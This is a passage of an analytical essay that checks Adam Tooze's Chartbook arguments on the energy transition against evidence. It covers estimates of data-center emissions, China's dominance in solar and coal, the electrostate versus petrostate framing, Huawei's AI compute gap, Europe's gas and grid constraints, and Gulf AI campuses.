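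Others think the tech companies' money has helped clean power more than anything else in years. The Financial Times column on the "energy squeeze" called tech "a key driver of the energy transition" while conceding that the industry's emissions were rising. Hyperscalers can afford high prices, and they sign contracts long enough for a developer to borrow against, which matters more now that Congress has cut the subsidies. When they buy the first few reactors or geothermal plants of a new design, they cover the cost of mistakes that later buyers can avoid. Utilities serving households would have trouble justifying that expense to a regulator.

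On this view, gas plants are less dangerous than they look because their emissions depend on how many hours they run. A turbine that powers a data center for three years while it waits for a grid connection, and then serves as a backup, burns far less gas than one that keeps running day and night. The argument is strongest for small generators on site. It is weak for a large plant that a utility has built around one customer, since the utility will want to sell the electricity. It is weakest for a campus that never gets a grid connection.

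So far the evidence favors the pessimists. The tech companies have bought a great deal of clean electricity, but their emissions have still risen. The gas plants are under construction now, while most of the new reactors are due after 2030. The optimists may yet be right about the 2030s, depending largely on whether the companies still want to pay extra for clean power once they no longer have to wait for electricity.

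### Two estimates of the emissions

Estimates of emissions from planned data centers differ widely, mainly because they cover different sets of projects. The *Financial Times* estimated 101.5 million tonnes a year from 60 planned sites. Alpine and colleagues (2026) give an upper estimate of 662 million tonnes for all the data centers that developers have proposed in the United States.

As a rough conversion, at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 101.5 million tonnes corresponds to about 250 TWh a year, or 29 GW of constant demand. Each of the 60 sites would draw a little under 500 megawatts on average, which is large but in line with what developers now propose. Taken as an annual total, 662 million tonnes would correspond to about 1,650 TWh, nine times what American data centers used in 2024 and far more than the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030. Even if every site ran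 on coal, which emits more per megawatt-hour, American data centers would have to more than triple their 2024 consumption to emit that much.

The upper figure is best read as a limit, because developers will cancel many of the projects in the pipeline, some of which are duplicates, and few of the rest will run at full power all year. The smaller figure is more plausible, but the 60 sites are also only plans, and the figure may leave out data centers that draw on fossil-fuel plants through the grid. If all 60 sites were built, they would add about an eighth as much to annual American emissions as Energy Innovation expected Project 2025 to add in 2030.

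## China, Europe and the Gulf compared with the United States

Tooze does not expect American policy to decide how fast the world decarbonizes. In *The beginning of a new era* (Chartbook 284, June 2024), he argued that it is misleading to call the energy transition "global" because it is happening mostly in China. He cited figures from the think tank Ember showing that China accounted for 606 TWh of the 627 TWh growth in world electricity demand in 2023 and installed more than half of the world's new wind and solar capacity that year.

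### How much of the transition is Chinese

Tooze made the same case in *How China's powerslide is driving the global green electricity transition* (Chartbook 386, May 2025), using data from the International Renewable Energy Agency. In 2023 and 2024 China accounted for nearly two thirds of the world's new wind and solar capacity, and the United States for less than 8 percent. China's electricity system is twice the size of America's, so relative to size China was adding wind and solar about four times as fast. Biden was president in those years, so Tooze says America had fallen far behind before Trump returned.

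One of Tooze's later comparisons overstates China's lead over the United States in building solar. In *Beyond the "Marshall Plan"* (Chartbook 409, September 2025), he reports that China installed more than 250 GW of solar in the first half of 2025, over twice as much as the rest of the world combined. He doubles this to get an annual rate, and finds that the United States installed only a tenth as much in its best year, 2024. But he also notes that Chinese developers were hurrying to beat a change in subsidies, and he expected the official total for the whole year to be only 300 to 310 GW. In 2024 China installed 277 GW and the United States 50 GW. Allowing for the size of the two systems, China was building solar nearly three times as fast, whereas Tooze's method gives a figure of five times.

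China's lead in manufacturing is larger still. Tooze put its share of solar module production at 80 to 85 percent in 2024. *China can decarbonise the world* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, puts it at 92 percent and China's share of wind turbine production at 82 percent. Chinese factories could make perhaps 1,200 GW of panels a year, while expected installations worldwide in 2025 were 650 to 700 GW. Tooze cites an estimate that the Chinese state spent about $50 billion on subsidies to build the industry between 2011 and 2023, and he thinks the money was very well spent. He denies that the capacity is excessive, since stabilizing the climate would take 700 to 1,000 GW of new solar every year. Even 1,000 GW a year would leave a sixth of the capacity idle, and Bruegel doubts that meeting the world's demand for green technology would eliminate China's overcapacity.

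The claim is weaker for electricity than for equipment. According to Ember's figures in Chartbook 284, China accounted for 47 percent of the world's growth in wind generation from 2015 to 2023 and 40 percent of the growth in solar generation. Those are very large shares for one country, but the rest of the world still accounted for more than half of the growth in both.

China also dominates the growth of fossil power. Tooze reports that coal generation grew more in China after 2015 than in the world as a whole, because it declined elsewhere, and that without China's new plants the world's fossil generating capacity would be shrinking. The Lowy Institute's *Green mirage* calls the Chinese model "green arbitrage", in which China burns coal to make the panels that let other countries look clean. Wang, Nordhaus and Ramachandran, writing in the *Breakthrough Journal*, are similarly scornful of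 China's new reputation as the world's climate savior. The objection is persuasive about Chinese factories but less so about the climate, because a solar panel usually generates the energy used to make it within a couple of years and then runs for decades.

Coal's share of electricity is falling in China too. REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026) shows that fossil fuels fell from 82 percent of the country's electricity in 2000 to 58 percent in 2025, with most of the drop after 2011. Myllyvirta (2025), in *Clean energy just put China's CO2 emissions into reverse for first time*, found that emissions fell by 1 percent over the year to March 2025 even though demand for power was rising quickly. Tooze relied on this analysis when he wrote that Chinese emissions may have peaked, though he warned readers that this was uncertain. By April 2026 he had gone further, suggesting on Sinica Podcast's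 *Adam Tooze is Chinamaxxing* that global emissions might be at their peak. A fall of 1 percent is too small to establish that China's emissions have peaked, and a few years of low rainfall or a new expansion of heavy industry could reverse it.

### What data centers have to do with it

Data centers hardly appear in these essays. In Chartbook 284, Tooze includes "data-processing" in a list of new uses for electricity and never mentions AI. Chartbook 409 has one sentence about data centers, in the Gulf. In Chartbook 386, he calls the hype around AI's power demands "hugely overdone", without giving a number, but adds that any growth in demand at all would be significant.

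Tooze reasons that American electricity consumption had been flat since the late 2000s. When demand is flat, a new solar farm can sell its output only by taking sales from an existing plant, whose owners have reason to resist. Growing demand removes that conflict, and demand in China has grown a great deal. By this argument, data centers could speed up the American energy transition simply by needing more power.

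Tooze's outlook has turned out to be half right. When he wrote, developers planned almost nothing but wind and solar, and he expected very little new gas capacity before 2028. Gas plant construction has surged since then. A growing market has room for gas plants as well as solar farms.

### Electrostates and petrostates

By 2026 commentators often contrasted China, the "electrostate", with America, the "petrostate". Tooze had used the contrast in the title of a lecture, and he came to regret how loosely people applied it. In *Electrostates v. petrostates* (Chartbook 439, April 2026), he defines an electrostate as a country that gets a large and rising share of its final energy as electricity. Final energy is the energy that reaches the user, such as petrol in a car or current from a socket. Electricity's share is about 30 percent and rising in China, while in Europe and the United States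 it has stayed near 22 percent for more than a decade.

A petrostate in the usual sense depends on oil and gas for its income. The industry accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the Saudi economy, by official figures, but only 7 to 8 percent of the American economy, by the estimate of the industry's own lobby. Even Texas, at 15 to 16 percent, is not a petrostate in this sense, and it produces more renewable electricity than any other state. A country can therefore pump oil and electrify at the same time, and Tooze concludes that "any economy can be an electrostate". He thinks how far a country electrifies depends on how well it is governed and has little to do with its underground resources.

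He then gives an explanation in which a country's oil resources matter quite a lot. China burns 15 to 16 million barrels of oil a day and produces at most 4 million, so it has a strong reason to replace oil with electricity. Saudi Arabia produces far more than it uses and has to worry about customers who are electrifying. Only the United States produces and burns so much that it could confine itself to a fossil-fuel economy, the danger Tooze described to Lennard. He calls the result a "closed petrostate" and thinks it would be a perverse choice, made for ideological reasons. The two parts of the argument are consistent if oil makes it easier for a country to refuse to electrify but does not prevent it from electrifying. The American petrostate would not be entirely closed, since on his figures the country consumes 6 to 7 million barrels a day more than it produces.

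The choice may also get harder to reverse. Rhodium Group, a research firm, reports that American investment in clean-technology factories fell by 17 percent in 2025, and that many planned projects have been canceled or are uncertain. Chinese investment is falling too, but it began to fall only after Chinese firms had become dominant.

Chartbook 439 also revises Tooze's view of the hyperscalers. In September 2025 he thought Trump's hostility to renewables would only raise their costs. He now describes them as "desperate to build out the US electrostate", with $650 billion to spend on computing in 2026, but held back by a grid that cannot connect new plants efficiently, whoever is president. He names the shortage of gas turbines as a main obstacle to an all-gas system. This account is much closer to the evidence on delay than his earlier remark about windmills.

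### Whether cheap power wins an AI race

Tooze does not claim in any of these essays that China's electricity will give it the lead in AI. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's power build-out could help it narrow the gap.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI sites in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal in performance to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a wide uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about fourteen times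 as much computing capacity as Horinger.

Electricity explains little of this gap. Horinger's computers draw about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or 18 percent of what Colossus 2 can draw. They have only 7 percent of its computing capacity, so the American site gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. If Huawei expanded Horinger to use as much power as Colossus 2, the site would need about 630,000 chips of the present kind, over 40 percent of the 1.5 million that Huawei had sold by March 2026, and would still have only two fifths of Colossus 2's capacity.

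Looking at a single site could mislead, because China might spread its chips among many smaller sites. The national figures are less lopsided. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 GW of data centers in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 GW in China. But those totals cover every kind of data center, and they measure power, which China has in abundance, rather than chips, which are in short supply there. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

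Chinese firms are building as though the shortage will end. The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, in August 2026 and plans to expand it to 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The state-owned newspaper presents the site as a triumph of the Chinese system, but its explanation that companies go there for cheap land, cheap electricity and a cool climate is believable. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in the same region, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

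Power would become the deciding factor if China could make enough good chips while American builders were still waiting for power from the grid. The LessWrong forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 for this reason. It assumes that Chinese firms, which cannot yet do extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, may have mastered it by then.

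Forecasts for the next few years favor Nvidia over Huawei. AI chips need a special fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable supplies of it to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Together, these would give Nvidia a roughly hundredfold lead in 2028, so Huawei's output from Chinese memory would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much memory would raise that only to about 11 percent. Cheap electricity helps China tolerate inefficient chips but can't make up for a difference that large, so the argument that Chinese power is an advantage applies to the 2030s.

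### Europe's gas and Europe's wires

Europe lacks both China's growth and America's gas. At the end of February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran, and the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping when European gas stocks were at their lowest in years. German storage was 27 percent full, compared with a recent seasonal average of 64 percent. In *Unseasonal war (2)* (Chartbook 437, March 2026), Tooze blames Europe for getting into this position again four years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Germany's economics minister, Katherina Reiche, wanted 20 GW of new gas plants for security of supply. Tooze grants that gas still has a role but considers solar panels and batteries a "far, far more convincing" answer.

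This advice fits poorly with the essay's focus on winter, because German solar panels produce very little in December and current batteries store electricity for hours, not months. Solar power can still help indirectly, since gas that power plants save in summer can be stored for winter. That would reduce imports, but Germany would still need some power plants that can run through a dark, windless week in January. A data center makes the problem slightly worse because it uses as much electricity that week as in June.

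Tooze does not mention data centers here. In Europe, the grid is often the more immediate limit on them. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to favor applicants who could bring their own generation or cut their demand on request, and new connections around Dublin largely stopped. Such a rule protects households from shortages, but it also encourages developers to burn gas on site, and Tooze wants Europe to escape its dependence on gas.

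Denmark has plenty of wind power and Finland has both wind and nuclear power, but the IEA's November 2026 outlook lists the two countries among the places where planned data centers far exceed what the grid can support. More solar panels would do little for a developer waiting for a grid connection. Tooze's 2024 remark that transmission was the key issue applies better to these countries than his advice to Germany does.

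### The Gulf

In *Malign coincidence* Tooze notes that Trump "has opened the door in the Gulf" for AI and that there is "plenty of energy there". The Gulf had that energy under Biden too but, like China, was short of advanced chips. Biden's officials had limited how many it could buy, partly for fear that the chips would end up in China. Trump's administration dropped Biden's broadest export rule in May 2025 and in the same month announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi with the government of the United Arab Emirates.

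OpenAI and its partners are to use 1 GW of the campus, and they planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. On that schedule, at least nine tenths of the site would still be unbuilt at the end of 2026. The region's data-center capacity also remains small. Everlyn and colleagues count about 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, a quarter of the American total. The war with Iran, which began five months after Tooze's remark, has given investors another reason for caution.

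Tooze hoped in Chartbook 409 that if America would not run AI on renewables at home, Trump's dealings might at least allow "solar power AI" in the desert. G42, the Emirati company building the campus, has named nuclear, solar and gas as the campus's power sources. The country's grid still gets most of its electricity from gas and about a quarter from one nuclear plant, so for now a data center on the grid runs largely on gas. This is consistent with Chartbook 439, where Tooze expects the Gulf states to remain petrostates with "electrostate sectors".

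A project near Abu Dhabi will show whether solar can supply power around the clock. Masdar, the state renewable energy company, announced in January 2025 that it would combine 5.2 GW of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW from 2027. The batteries alone could supply that much power for 19 hours. Masdar put the cost at about $6 billion, less than a fifth of what it costs to build a gigawatt of AI data center capacity.
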